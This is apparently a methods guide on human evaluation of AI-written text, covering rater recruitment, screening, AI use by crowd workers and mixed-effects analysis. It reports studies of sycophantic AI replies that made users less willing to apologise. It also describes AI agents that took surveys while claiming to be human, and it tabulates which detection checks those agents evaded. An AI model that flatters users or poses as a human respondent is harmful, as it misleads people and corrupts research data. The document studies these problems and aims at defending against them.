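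The human lists are harder to explain this way. They used an average of 4.4 of the 20 available sources, fewer than the human essays or news articles, yet workers graded them 3.5 for covering more aspects of the topic and the essays 2.9. A few sources can cover many aspects, but the bullet points probably made the answers look broader than they were. Workers also found GPT-4o's answers easier to follow than the human ones (3.9 compared with 3.1), although GPT-4o's scored at university level on a readability formula and the human answers at high school level. The workers may have been right, because readability formulas don't measure how well a text is organised.

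Researchers should therefore have someone with the sources check the facts separately, rather than rely on crowd ratings for accuracy. They can also copy Wu and Aji's method in a pilot by putting deliberate errors in well-written text. For example, a few warm condolence messages could mention the death of a mother when the situation describes the death of a father. If the error barely lowers the messages' ratings, the raters are responding to tone and paying little attention to content.

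### When people prefer text that may not help them

Even careful raters may prefer a text that is bad for them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) investigated this in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people, focusing on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either supported the poster's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. The team had instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified.

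An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the questions. Participants rated the quality of the response and how right or wrong their own behaviour had been. To measure willingness to repair the relationship, the team used three statements, including "I should apologize for what happened", and combined the answers into one score. The table shows the estimated effect of a sycophantic response, in points on seven-point scales.

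| Measure | Imagined disputes, first experiment | Imagined disputes, second experiment | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

A company that relied on the quality ratings would pick the version that left people surer of themselves and less willing to apologise. The conclusions were the same in an analysis that did not assume equal steps on the scales. Participants who imagined a dispute also wrote a message to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

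The second experiment also showed that ratings can change without a significant change in the effect on readers. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. The human label raised quality ratings by 0.64 points but had no significant effect on participants' belief that they were right or their willingness to repair the relationship.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. Cheng and colleagues left one out because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. The sycophantic replies in the third experiment also may not have served people worse. The imagined disputes came with the forum's verdict, but nobody had independently judged the real conflicts, and some of those participants may have had nothing to apologise for. All three experiments measured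 what people intended to do, not whether they later did it.

People may not prefer flattery in every setting. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) studied 1,500 participants across 30 kinds of decision. The AI was measurably sycophantic, but its advice still moved people away from their initial leanings on average, because the information in it generally outweighed the flattery. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened this effect, which fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that sycophancy makes people surer of themselves. But participants did not prefer the more sycophantic AI. People may want validation more in a personal quarrel than in an ordinary decision, so researchers can't tell in advance whether ratings will match benefits.

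Treating preference as the goal seems reasonable if everything else is equal. Pham and colleagues argue that a text-generation system's success ultimately depends on its users' experience, not on a technical score, and Belz and colleagues find it hard to imagine circumstances in which lower user satisfaction would make a system better. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, however, the more satisfying replies also made people less willing to repair a relationship.

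Preference is a good target when the person choosing is the person the text is for, can see everything that matters while reading, and won't harm anyone else by their choice. Jokes and bedtime stories usually meet these conditions. Advice about a quarrel often doesn't, because users may not see their own faults and the other person bears some of the harm if the advice is bad.

For condolence messages, the bereaved person's preference is a sensible target, but the company's customers will choose the messages, and the crowd workers in the study are neither customers nor recipients. The company could ask recently bereaved people which of two messages they would rather have received. This would still measure preference, but among people much closer to the intended readers.

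## Recruiting raters and checking their answers

Recently bereaved people are hard to recruit in large numbers, so the condolence study relies mainly on crowd workers. How well crowd workers can stand in for the intended readers depends on what they judge.

### Crowds and experts

Crowd workers suit studies of how ordinary readers respond to texts for the general public, such as jokes, political messages or customer emails. Tasks that require knowledge most people lack, such as noticing that a literature review omits an important paper, need experts. Gehrmann and colleagues cite research in which crowd workers could rate most qualities of a text but struggled to judge whether it was useful or redundant. But an expert panel could mislead a publisher of popular fiction, because Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that expert writers preferred human imitations of well-known authors while ordinary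 readers preferred AI ones.

Expertise sometimes improves raters' accuracy only a little. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked people to predict it from the rest of the text. Lay readers were right about half the time, law students barely more often, and lawyers 59% of the time.

For stories, the difference between crowds and experts was larger, at least with older models. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) used 200 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, each with a story by a forum user and stories by GPT-2. Three Mechanical Turk workers rated each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. Workers gave the human and GPT-2 stories similar scores when they saw only one kind, and rated the human stories higher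 only when they saw both together. English teachers preferred the human stories even when they rated the two kinds separately. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) repeated the comparison with new teachers, who had no clear preference on grammar but otherwise favoured the human stories. Crowd workers may therefore miss a difference because they have nothing to compare a text with, which is a good reason to have every rater judge both conditions.

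Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 Mechanical Turk workers whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or a machine. The workers were right 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3. Three practice examples with explanations raised accuracy to only 55%. The team also classified 150 of the workers' explanations, which mentioned form, such as spelling and style, almost twice as often as content. Workers disagreed about whether spelling mistakes were a sign of a human or a machine author.

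Experience with AI writing makes a big difference to how well raters identify AI-generated text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired nine freelancers to identify AI-written articles. The four who rarely or never used AI for writing caught 57% of the AI articles but also called about half of the human ones AI, and still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The five who often used AI for writing caught 93% of the AI articles in the same batch and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. Over five batches, the majority vote of these five was wrong about only one of 300 articles.

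The majority vote hides some variation among the five raters. One of them caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer model. The team had recruited four of the five because they resembled an early participant who did extremely well, so the results show what some frequent users can do, not how frequent users perform on average. All the models date from 2024.

In blind rating, guesses as accurate as those of the five frequent users would lower the AI texts' ratings by about 0.7 points, according to the earlier rough formula and the 0.81-point label effect from the poetry experiment. Guesses as accurate as those of the other four would lower them by about 0.04. People who are rating warmth may not think about authorship, so 0.7 is closer to a maximum. But many crowd workers now know AI writing well. In a survey of 2,500 Prolific workers by Guntuku's team, about 63% used ChatGPT at least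 weekly. Researchers who compare human and AI texts should ask about AI use after the last rating and report the results for frequent users separately.

Raters' first language and annotation experience may also affect their judgments. Candello and colleagues asked 57 participants to compare AI answers with rewritten versions, and looked for effects of location, first language, AI experience and annotation experience. When judging fairness, participants chose the rewritten answer 88% of the time, but non-native English speakers had 85% lower odds of choosing it than native speakers (p = .0002). When judging relevance, participants without annotation experience were less likely to choose the rewritten answer (p = .04).

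Only the language result is convincing. Four characteristics and four criteria make 16 tests, so a p-value of .04 is likely to occur by chance, and only six participants had annotation experience. None of the characteristics significantly affected overall preference, although the abstract suggests a broader influence. All the participants also worked for one company. Still, if the condolence messages are for customers in several countries, the researchers should recruit raters from each country.

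### Screening

Platforms let researchers admit only workers with a high approval rate, which means earlier clients accepted most of their work. This filter achieves little because almost everyone passes it. Karpinska's team cites an estimate that 95% of Mechanical Turk workers had an approval rate of 98% or higher. The team had human-written stories rated with no filter, with a minimum approval rate of 90%, and with that minimum plus 1,000 approved tasks. Average coherence scores were 3.92, 4.07 and 3.85 respectively, with no sign that stricter filters found better readers. Researchers on Prolific also approve almost everything. Guntuku's team found that they approved 99.7% of submissions made without AI help and 99.6% of those made with it, including all 60 AI-assisted submissions to studies that had clearly prohibited AI.

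Restricting workers by country made more difference. Workers from English-speaking countries gave the stories an average of 4.11 for coherence, and workers elsewhere gave them 3.45. Country is only a proxy for fluency, so a short reading test would measure it more directly.

Even with every filter applied, ratings varied from day to day. Karpinska and colleagues ran an identical task on three days with different workers, and average likability ranged from 3.37 to 3.73. A team that collected ratings of chatbot A on one day and chatbot B on another could mistake such a shift for a difference in quality.

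Pay affects how carefully people read, especially when researchers pay by the item. Karpinska's team paid $0.20 per story. A careful reader who took 80 seconds per story would earn $9 an hour, while one worker, who took a median of 13 seconds, earned at a rate of about $55 an hour. An hourly rate based on careful reading in a pilot is fairer, and limiting the number of items per person reduces the reward for rushing. But generous pay doesn't guarantee good data. In Guntuku's study, AI help was more common in better-paid and longer tasks, perhaps because they were more demanding.

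Attention checks work better than approval rates, but their quality varies. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, compared three ways of removing people who make no effort to answer truthfully, using a November 2024 online survey of 11,114 Americans. The first used trap questions with an obvious answer, such as whether the person had ever visited the International Space Station. The second was a commercial prescreening service that combined short questions with technical checks. The third kept only people whose name and address matched a voter register.

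| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave irrelevant, nonsensical or AI-like written answers | 12% | 7% | 5% | about 12% |
| Average effect of listing an answer first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |

Trap questions did about as well as prescreening while removing far fewer people. Removing people who say "yes" to absurd questions is bound to reduce "yes" answers elsewhere, which explains part of this success. Answer order also had a smaller effect on the remaining people's answers, which is better evidence that they were paying attention.

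Screening respondents with the voter register made the data worse because it removed the wrong people. Among those who refused to give their name and address, only 3% answered "yes" to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Careful people may have been more protective of their privacy. A strict-sounding rule can therefore make data worse, and researchers need to test it against an independent sign of quality. Pew's sample came from a general survey marketplace, so the 18% figure may not apply to Prolific.

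In a rating study, a question about the text itself is more useful than one about space travel. The condolence researchers could show a practice message and ask who had died. Such questions separate careful raters from others even when some people use AI. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and privacy. They flagged people as likely AI users if they repeatedly copied questions and pasted answers, or admitted using AI. Only 67% of the flagged people passed a comprehension question, compared with 91% of the rest. Chatbots answered the question easily, so many of the flagged people had probably clicked an answer themselves without reading.

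Minimum times catch some careless raters. Karpinska's team removed workers whose median time per story was under 40 seconds, which eliminated 42% of ratings on average. They calculated the times themselves because Amazon's figures included time when a task sat open in another tab. The condolence study's three-minute limit is lenient by comparison. If chatbot A's messages average 120 words and chatbot B's 60, five messages from each contain 900 words in total. To finish in three minutes, a rater would have to read 300 words a minute, which is faster than most adults read, and would have no time left to give ratings or reasons.

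A minimum completion time won't catch most AI users, though. The people flagged in Xu and Malkin's survey took a median of about ten minutes, and the others took six. The difference was not statistically significant, but the survey gives no evidence that AI users are unusually fast.

### How exclusions can create a difference

Researchers can create a false difference between conditions if they exclude raters for something that happens after they start reading. Suppose chatbots A and B are equally warm, and 200 people read only A's messages while another 200 read only B's. In each group, half the raters enjoy the messages and give them a 5, and half are bored and give them a 3, so both chatbots average 4.

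Suppose B's messages are longer, so 40 of its bored readers start skimming and fail an attention question at the end, while nobody in A's group does. The researchers drop those 40 people. B's average becomes (100 × 5 + 60 × 3)/160 = 4.25, and B looks a quarter of a point warmer because the dropped readers had given it low ratings.

The condolence study is less vulnerable because each rater reads five messages from each chatbot, so excluding a rater removes the same number of ratings from both. Excluding individual ratings would bring the problem back. For example, a 15-second minimum per message would remove many more ratings of B's 60-word messages than of A's 120-word ones, since an ordinary reader can finish the shorter ones in about 15 seconds.

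Clark and colleagues excluded 445 people (18.6%) because their explanations were vague, copied from the task or inconsistent with their answers. This was a reasonable way to find careless workers, but people wrote the explanations after reading the texts, and each person read texts from only one model. If GPT-3's texts were harder to judge, honest workers who read them may have written vaguer explanations and been excluded more often.

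Attention checks are safest before raters see the first real text, because the conditions can't have affected anyone yet. These early checks won't identify people who lose concentration later, so a long task also needs a check near the end. For later checks, researchers should apply the exclusion rule without seeing the scores, report how many people they dropped from each condition, and repeat the analysis with everyone included.

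Registering the rule matters because exclusions can change results substantially. On one of the three days in Karpinska's study, the 40-second rule raised the average coherence rating from 3.92 to 4.33.

### How many raters use AI

Estimates of AI use by crowd workers range from 1% to over 80%. The high estimates first came from writing tasks. For *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues paid Prolific workers in 2023 to summarise scientific abstracts. They trained a program to distinguish AI summaries from human ones written before chatbots were available, and used it to estimate how many of the new summaries involved AI.

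| Study | Workers | Task | Evidence of AI use | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | 161 on Prolific | Summarising abstracts | A program's judgment of the text | 33–35% of summaries |
| Xu and Malkin | 50 on Prolific | Survey with written answers | Copying and pasting, or admission | 8% of workers |
| Xu and Malkin | 49 on Mechanical Turk | The same survey | The same | 84% of workers |
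| Guntuku | 408 on Prolific | All their studies over three years | ChatGPT histories | 1% of submissions |

Much of the gap comes from the difference in tasks. Summarising a scientific abstract is tedious, and a chatbot can do it easily, so workers have an unusually strong reason to use one. Guntuku's figure is an average over more than 127,000 studies, and in many of them workers would have gained little from using AI.

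The platform matters even more. Xu and Malkin used the same survey, pay and minimum approval rate on both platforms in summer 2025, but found about ten times as much suspected AI use on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific, so a few people may have been running many accounts. Mechanical Turk has since closed, and its figure is weak evidence about Prolific today. The Prolific estimate, four people out of 50, is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 19%.

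Different ways of detecting AI use also produce different estimates for the same people. In a second experiment with 720 workers, Veselovsky's team looked for near-certain signs of AI use, such as pasted fragments of the ChatGPT interface, and found them for 31 people (4%). The program's estimates were much higher, at 28% with no restrictions and 16% under one of the strictest conditions. Looking for near-certain signs misses anyone who is moderately careful, and the program can mistake conventional human writing for AI. Only 11 of the 31 admitted using AI, so asking people isn't reliable either.

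Guntuku's team had the most direct evidence because they could see what workers asked ChatGPT during a study. They could not see workers' use of other chatbots, which about three-quarters used more than once a month, so the 1% estimate may be too low. But they studied only people who used ChatGPT every week, which would push the estimate up.

Finally, the studies count different things. In Guntuku's data, 68% of workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but they averaged about 1,750 submissions each, so a single lapse in three years was enough to put someone in that group. Only 5% of workers were responsible for 64% of the assisted submissions, so platforms are in a better position to find these workers than researchers who see each person once.

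Self-reports seem to miss many occasional users. In the survey of 2,500 workers, 11% said they had used AI for a study, and the estimate was 14% when the question format kept individual answers secret. If the 63% who used ChatGPT weekly had behaved like the workers who shared their chat histories, at least 43% of the sample should have said yes. The gap may arise partly because some workers forgot a single use among hundreds of studies, or because people who share their chat histories aren't typical.

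For the condolence study, the 1% figure is probably the best starting point. If the raters behaved like the average worker, about four of the 400 would use AI somewhere. About 53% of the assisted submissions included AI help with choices, ratings or exact answers, so about two of the 400 would use it for these. Requiring raters to write reasons could raise both numbers. Prolific's optional AI detector checks only open-ended questions, so it would miss AI help with ratings.

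Asking people not to use AI takes little effort and probably helps. Xu and Malkin's study flagged four Prolific workers for AI use without such a request and none of the 50 who were asked, though that difference could be chance. In Veselovsky's experiment, a direct request combined with showing the abstract as an image cut estimated AI use from 28% to 16%. A vague request to use "your own words" had no significant effect. Blocking copy and paste is harder to recommend, because when Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, 29% of responses contained one-word or irrelevant answers to the open questions.

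Researchers handle suspected AI answers in different ways. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free text from crowds. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written answers, usually because of the style or an unusually fast finish. Most of the 44 excluded the answers, but 27% kept them with a label and 14% kept them with no special treatment. This choice could change a study's results, so it belongs in the preregistration.

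### Agents that take surveys

An AI agent can complete a whole survey on its own. The political scientist Sean Westwood warned in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025) that such agents could keep up a consistent persona and pass standard checks. They still seem rare. Guntuku's team cites a 2026 estimate that agents make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms.

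In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested how well common checks detect AI agents. Nine agents each took the same survey 40 times in early 2026. The table shows the average rate across the nine agents and the lowest and highest rates for any single agent.

| Check | Average share of runs detected | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|
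| A checkbox invisible to people | 59% | 3–100% |
| The most effective hidden instruction | 56% | 0–100% |
| reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors' behaviour | 34% | 0–100% |
| A record of attempts to paste text | 22% | 0–100% |
| A question about a visual illusion | 14% | 0–43% |
| Asking whether the respondent used AI | 6% | 0–40% |
| Cloudflare's automated-traffic detection | 0% | 0% |

No single check caught all the agents, though each agent failed at least one. The agents rarely disclosed that they were AI, partly because the team had told them to identify themselves as human. The three agents that Xu and Malkin tested often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys meant for people.

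Rilla and colleagues compared the agents' responses with those of 3,242 people on Prolific and found that written answers separated the two groups best. The agents' written answers were far from the human average, while their ratings and response times were much closer to it. Because the study compared averages, it doesn't show how often a researcher could identify a single agent from its answers. But it suggests that the written reasons in the condolence study will be more useful for detection than the warmth scores. Three of the agents ran on a single high-end computer and cost only electricity to run, so the low numbers of agents on today's platforms may not last.

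When agents are rare, false alarms matter more than the detection rate. Suppose four of the condolence study's 400 raters are agents, and a check catches 59% of agents but also flags 5% of real people. It would remove about two agents and 20 people. Requiring two independent signs would greatly reduce the false alarms, at the cost of missing more agents. The researchers might therefore register these rules:

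- Ask everyone not to use AI. Ask at the end whether they did, and promise that the answer won't affect their pay.
- Put two questions about a practice message before the first real message, and admit only people who answer at least one correctly.
- Drop a whole person, never a single rating, if they admit using AI, finish in under three minutes, or show at least two of the listed signs of automation.
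- Pay everyone who finishes, because the signs are too unreliable to justify withholding wages.

Careless respondents may be a bigger problem than AI-generated answers. In Pew's survey, 18% of respondents failed a trap question, but only about 1% gave written answers that looked AI-generated. The survey is from 2024, and the coders could have missed subtler AI text, but the difference is large.

### What bad answers do to the results

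If a share *p* of the ratings comes from AI, the average gap between two chatbots is:

observed gap = (1 − *p*) × human gap + *p* × AI gap

If people rate chatbot A 0.4 points warmer than chatbot B, but 10% of the ratings come from an AI that rates the two equally, the observed gap shrinks to 0.36. At 1%, it would be 0.396, a change too small to notice. An AI with a strong preference distorts the result more. If it rates A two points warmer and supplies 10% of the ratings, the observed gap is 0.56, and it would be 0.20 even if people had no preference. This is a particular risk in studies that compare human and AI writing, because many LLM judges favour AI text.

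In published simulations, AI assistance has both reduced and inflated estimates. Guntuku's team cites one simulation in which 10% AI assistance reduced an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, and another in which 4.4% AI assistance inflated an estimate by 2.3 percentage points. Both assumed more than four times the rate of AI use that the team observed.

Careless respondents can bias an average too. In Pew's survey, those who gave problematic written answers favoured Donald Trump by 29 points, although the survey showed the candidates in random order. In an earlier Pew study about the 2020 election, careless respondents strongly favoured Joe Biden. Mercer suggests that many of them name the winner. Raters who guess which text they are supposed to like could introduce a similar bias.

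Random clicking spreads ratings out. Suppose genuine ratings average about 5 on the seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.2, and 18% of ratings are random. The standard deviation rises to about 1.4 and the 0.4-point gap shrinks to 0.33. In a simple comparison of independent ratings, the researchers would need about twice as many ratings to detect the gap.

Ratings probably become more alike when raters use AI to answer. The direct evidence comes from text, where Veselovsky's team found that AI-assisted summaries resembled one another more than human ones did. If the same holds for ratings, the data would show more agreement than raters really have. Recruiting more raters would not solve this, because people who consult the same chatbot share its errors. If 10% of raters use a chatbot that overrates a message by one point, the message's average will be 0.1 points too high however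 many people take part.

Written reasons are the worst affected. The people whom Xu and Malkin flagged wrote longer answers about drone data than the other participants did (a median of 31 words compared with 12) and mentioned more themes (four compared with one). They were also less likely to want their data deleted (11% compared with about 30%).

A few AI comments can therefore strongly affect a count of themes. If 40 of 400 comments come from AI and mention four themes each, while the other 360 mention one each, AI supplies 160 of the 520 mentions, or 31%. With only four AI comments, the share would be about 4%. The condolence researchers should also choose quotations at random within each theme. AI comments are often the most detailed and polished, so picking the most eloquent ones would favour them.

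## How many texts and raters, and how to analyse them

The condolence study ends with 4,000 usable ratings, 2,000 for each chatbot. The ratings are not independent, because each message has 50 ratings and each rater gives ten.

### The design effect

The design effect measures how much information this overlap costs. Suppose each message gets *m* ratings, and a share *ρ* of the variance in ratings (the square of the standard deviation) lies between messages from the same chatbot. Then:

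design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

With 50 ratings per message and 10% of the variance in ratings between messages, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.10 = 5.9. Each chatbot's average over 2,000 ratings is therefore about as precise as an average of 2,000 / 5.9 ≈ 339 independent ratings.

Ignoring the overlap can change the conclusion. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and chatbot A is rated 0.1 points warmer than chatbot B. Treating the ratings as independent gives a standard error of 0.038 for the difference and a p-value of .008. Using 339 effective ratings per chatbot gives a standard error of 0.092 and a p-value of .28. If the two chatbots were equally warm, the analysis that ignores the overlap would find a significant difference about 42% of the time instead of 5%.

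The figure of 339 is only a rough guide, because it ignores the pairing of messages by situation and clustering by rater. Pairing usually makes the comparison more precise, since a difficult situation lowers both chatbots' scores. A generous rater raises both chatbots' scores equally, which leaves the difference between them unchanged, but raters who differ in which chatbot they prefer make that difference more uncertain.

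Recruiting more raters barely helps. If A's 40 messages happen to be slightly better than its usual work, another thousand raters would make the estimate for those messages more precise but wouldn't correct for that luck. With 40 messages and 10% of the variance in ratings lying between messages, the effective sample size can't exceed 40/0.10 = 400 per chatbot. The last column of the table shows each design's power, which is the probability of a significant result if the true difference is 0.2 points.

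| Messages per chatbot | Ratings per message | Ratings per chatbot | Effective ratings | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 339 | 58% |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 367 | 62% |
| 40 | 500 | 20,000 | 393 | 65% |
| 80 | 25 | 2,000 | 588 | 82% |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 1,053 | 97% |

Collecting 20,000 ratings of the same 40 messages, instead of 2,000, raises power from 58% to 65%. Spreading the original 2,000 ratings over 80 messages raises it to 82% at almost no extra cost, because a chatbot can write the 40 new messages in minutes. The researchers also need 40 new situations, because more messages about the same situations would give little evidence of how the chatbots handle others.

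### Clark's fallacy

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark called this problem the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". He illustrated it with a thought experiment that *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells and applies to claims about GPT-4. Two experimenters want to know whether people respond differently to nouns and verbs. Each picks some nouns and verbs at random and tests them on a group of participants. One finds significantly higher scores for nouns, and the other for verbs. Both results may be correct for the words tested, but neither supports a claim about nouns and verbs in general.

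The experimenters had only a sample of words but treated them as fixed, as if no other words mattered. Treating texts as fixed is a mistake only when the claim covers texts that weren't tested. If the company plans to send these exact 80 messages as templates, the researchers don't need to allow for other messages. But if it wants to know which chatbot will write warmer messages next month, the 80 messages are a sample, just as the 400 raters are.

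Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, work out how the number of stimuli limits statistical power in psychology experiments. They cite a meta-analysis of one research area in which studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 people or other targets to judge. Suppose a study has eight texts, four per condition, and differences between texts account for 30% of the variance. By their formula, the power to detect a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation) levels off at about 20%, however many people take part. With 32 texts, it levels off at about 70%.

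Judd and colleagues generally recommend adding to whichever sample is smaller, texts or participants, if both vary about equally. They also show that giving each participant different texts provides more statistical power than giving everyone the same ones. If 30 people each judge 15 texts, the study needs 15 texts if everyone sees the same ones and 450 if everyone sees different ones. Psychologists often can't find 450 suitable photographs or stories, but researchers studying AI text can generate 450 texts. Röttger and colleagues' 10,008 political paragraphs show that this is practical.

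*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports the advice to add texts when the goal is to rank systems. On a fixed budget, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. But the advice has exceptions. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons of how closely two models match human judgments, and found that extra ratings per item helped more than extra items when the metric was the average size of a model's errors. Extra items helped more when the metric was the number of items on which each model came closer to the human answer.

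### A model with texts and raters

A mixed-effects model separates these sources of variation. A simple version for the condolence study is:

y = b0 + b1 · condition + u(text) + v(rater) + e

Here *y* is one warmth rating, and condition is 1 for chatbot A and 0 for chatbot B.

- b0 is the average rating for chatbot B.
- b1 is the average difference between A and B, which the study is meant to estimate.
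- u(text) is how much warmer or colder this message is than the chatbot's average.
- v(rater) is how generous or strict this rater is.
- e is everything else, such as a rater's mood or a slip of the mouse.

Suppose b0 is 4.6 and b1 is 0.4. A generous rater (+0.5) reads one of chatbot A's weaker messages (−0.3) but likes it for some reason of their own (+0.8). The rating is 4.6 + 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 6.

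The software treats each message's u as a draw from a larger population of messages and estimates how much u varies across that population. It does the same for raters. The uncertainty in b1 then includes the chance that other messages or raters would have produced a different estimate.

The condolence study needs two additions. Both chatbots wrote about each situation, so the model should have a term for the situation. Raters may also differ in how much they prefer A to B, so b1 should be able to vary between raters. In the notation of R, a free statistics program, the full formula is:

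`warmth ~ chatbot + (1 | situation) + (1 | message) + (1 + chatbot | rater)`

This is the formula to put in the registration. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* (Brysbaert and Debeer, 2025) gives step-by-step instructions for researchers who know only simpler tests. Judd and colleagues warn against telling the software that texts belong to individual raters when many raters read the same ones. This common error amounts to ignoring the variation between texts.

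A single model that accounts for variation across both raters and texts is better than the older practice of running two separate analyses, one on rater averages and one on text averages, and trusting a result that is significant in both. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that the older practice improves on analysing only rater averages but doesn't keep the false positive rate at 5%.

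Ignoring that the same person rated many texts also makes results look too certain. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used data in which 123 people had each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. They simulated a comparison between a model that matched the human ratings and a copy with 30% of its responses scrambled. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was .019 if the analysis ignored which ratings came from the same person and .045 if it accounted for this. The effect was larger for social media comments rated in batches of 20, where accounting for raters increased the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

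### Scales, choices and robust errors

The model above assumes equal steps on the warmth scale, but an ordinal model does not. In an ordinal model, each rater has an impression of warmth on a continuous scale, and six cut-points divide that scale into the seven possible answers. A rater answers 6 if their impression falls between the fifth and sixth cut-points. The software estimates where the cut-points are, so they can be unevenly spaced. The results are harder to explain to a company than "0.4 points warmer", so researchers often report the equal-steps model and use the ordinal one as a check.

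If raters choose between two messages, A and B, the outcome is binary and a logistic model is suitable. The model predicts the logarithm of the odds of choosing A. If 70% of raters choose A, the odds are 70/30 = 2.33. If they choose A and B equally often, the logarithm of the odds is 0. As before, the model has terms for the rater and the pair of messages. The researchers also have to decide in advance whether to leave out ties or split them between the chatbots.

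Cluster-robust standard errors are a simpler alternative to a mixed model and require fewer assumptions. Researchers keep the plain difference between averages but calculate its uncertainty from how much whole groups of ratings vary, such as all the ratings for one situation. The groups have to account for both texts and raters, and the method tends to understate the uncertainty when there are few groups. Ten poems would be too few, though forty situations may be just enough.

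### 1,999 judgments of 41 documents

*Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) shows how much clustering can matter. In this experiment, 21 people wrote short opinion pieces for and against remote work, with a chatbot available to help. Twelve saw a warning that an AI detector would scan their text. Then 251 judges read pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and picked the one "written by a human". The judges didn't know that both writers had access to AI. They picked the warned writer's piece in 54.13% of 1,999 choices. A test that treated the choices as independent gave p = .000243.

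The experiment had only 41 documents, so each one appeared in about 98 pairs on average. Each judge made about eight choices. Judges picked the least convincing document 30% of the time and the most convincing 76% of the time, so the result depends heavily on which writers happened to be in each group.

One warned writer, P26, wrote both pieces without sending the chatbot a message. Judges correctly picked these pieces as human 72% and 76% of the time. Without P26, judges picked the unwarned writer's piece in 872 of 1,821 choices (47.9%), and the p-value is about .075 even if we treat all the choices as independent. Tabach reports that the effect is weaker without P26 but concludes that no single document drives the result.

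We can also estimate a p-value for all 1,999 choices that allows for differences between documents. The paper lists the rates for 13 of the 41 documents and averages for each group. Even if the other 28 documents varied as little as those averages allow, the standard error of the 54.13% would be about 2.9 percentage points instead of 1.1, and p would be at least about .15. The 1,999 choices would then be equivalent to fewer than 300 independent ones. The true p-value is probably higher, because two pieces by the same writer tend to get similar results, and it was writers who received the warning.

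Tabach acknowledges that the p-value may be too small and plans a mixed-effects analysis. For now, the paper argues that the effect is consistent across both sides of the debate and most levels of confidence and reading time. But all of these comparisons use texts by the same 21 writers, so a few unusually convincing writers in the warned group would produce the same consistency. The warning may still have had an effect, perhaps by leading some people to write without the chatbot, but finding out would require many more writers.

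### Planning for enough power

Researchers usually aim for at least 80% power. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, give the example of a population in which 65% of people prefer one system to another. A sample of 100 people would show a significant preference more than 80% of the time, but a sample of 25 only about 30% of the time.

Formulas for power become complicated once a study has both texts and raters, so Card and colleagues recommend simulation. For the condolence study, it would work like this:

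1. Choose the smallest gap worth detecting, such as 0.2 points.
2. Estimate how much messages and raters vary, from a pilot or an earlier study.
3. Have a computer draw random values for 80 messages, 400 raters and 4,000 leftover errors, and add them up to make 4,000 imaginary ratings.
4. Run the registered analysis on these ratings and record whether chatbot A comes out significantly warmer.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times. The share of significant results is the power.

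The second step involves the most guesswork, so it makes sense to try several values. If 19% of the variance lay between messages, as it did in Festor and colleagues' relationship advice, power for a 0.2-point gap would fall from 58% to about 38%. *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* (Kumle, Võ and Draschkow, 2021) provides a tutorial and software for this kind of simulation, including how to choose the number of texts.

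Low power also makes significant results misleading. In the 38% case, the observed gap must reach about 0.24 points to be significant. If the true gap is 0.2, every significant result will exaggerate it.

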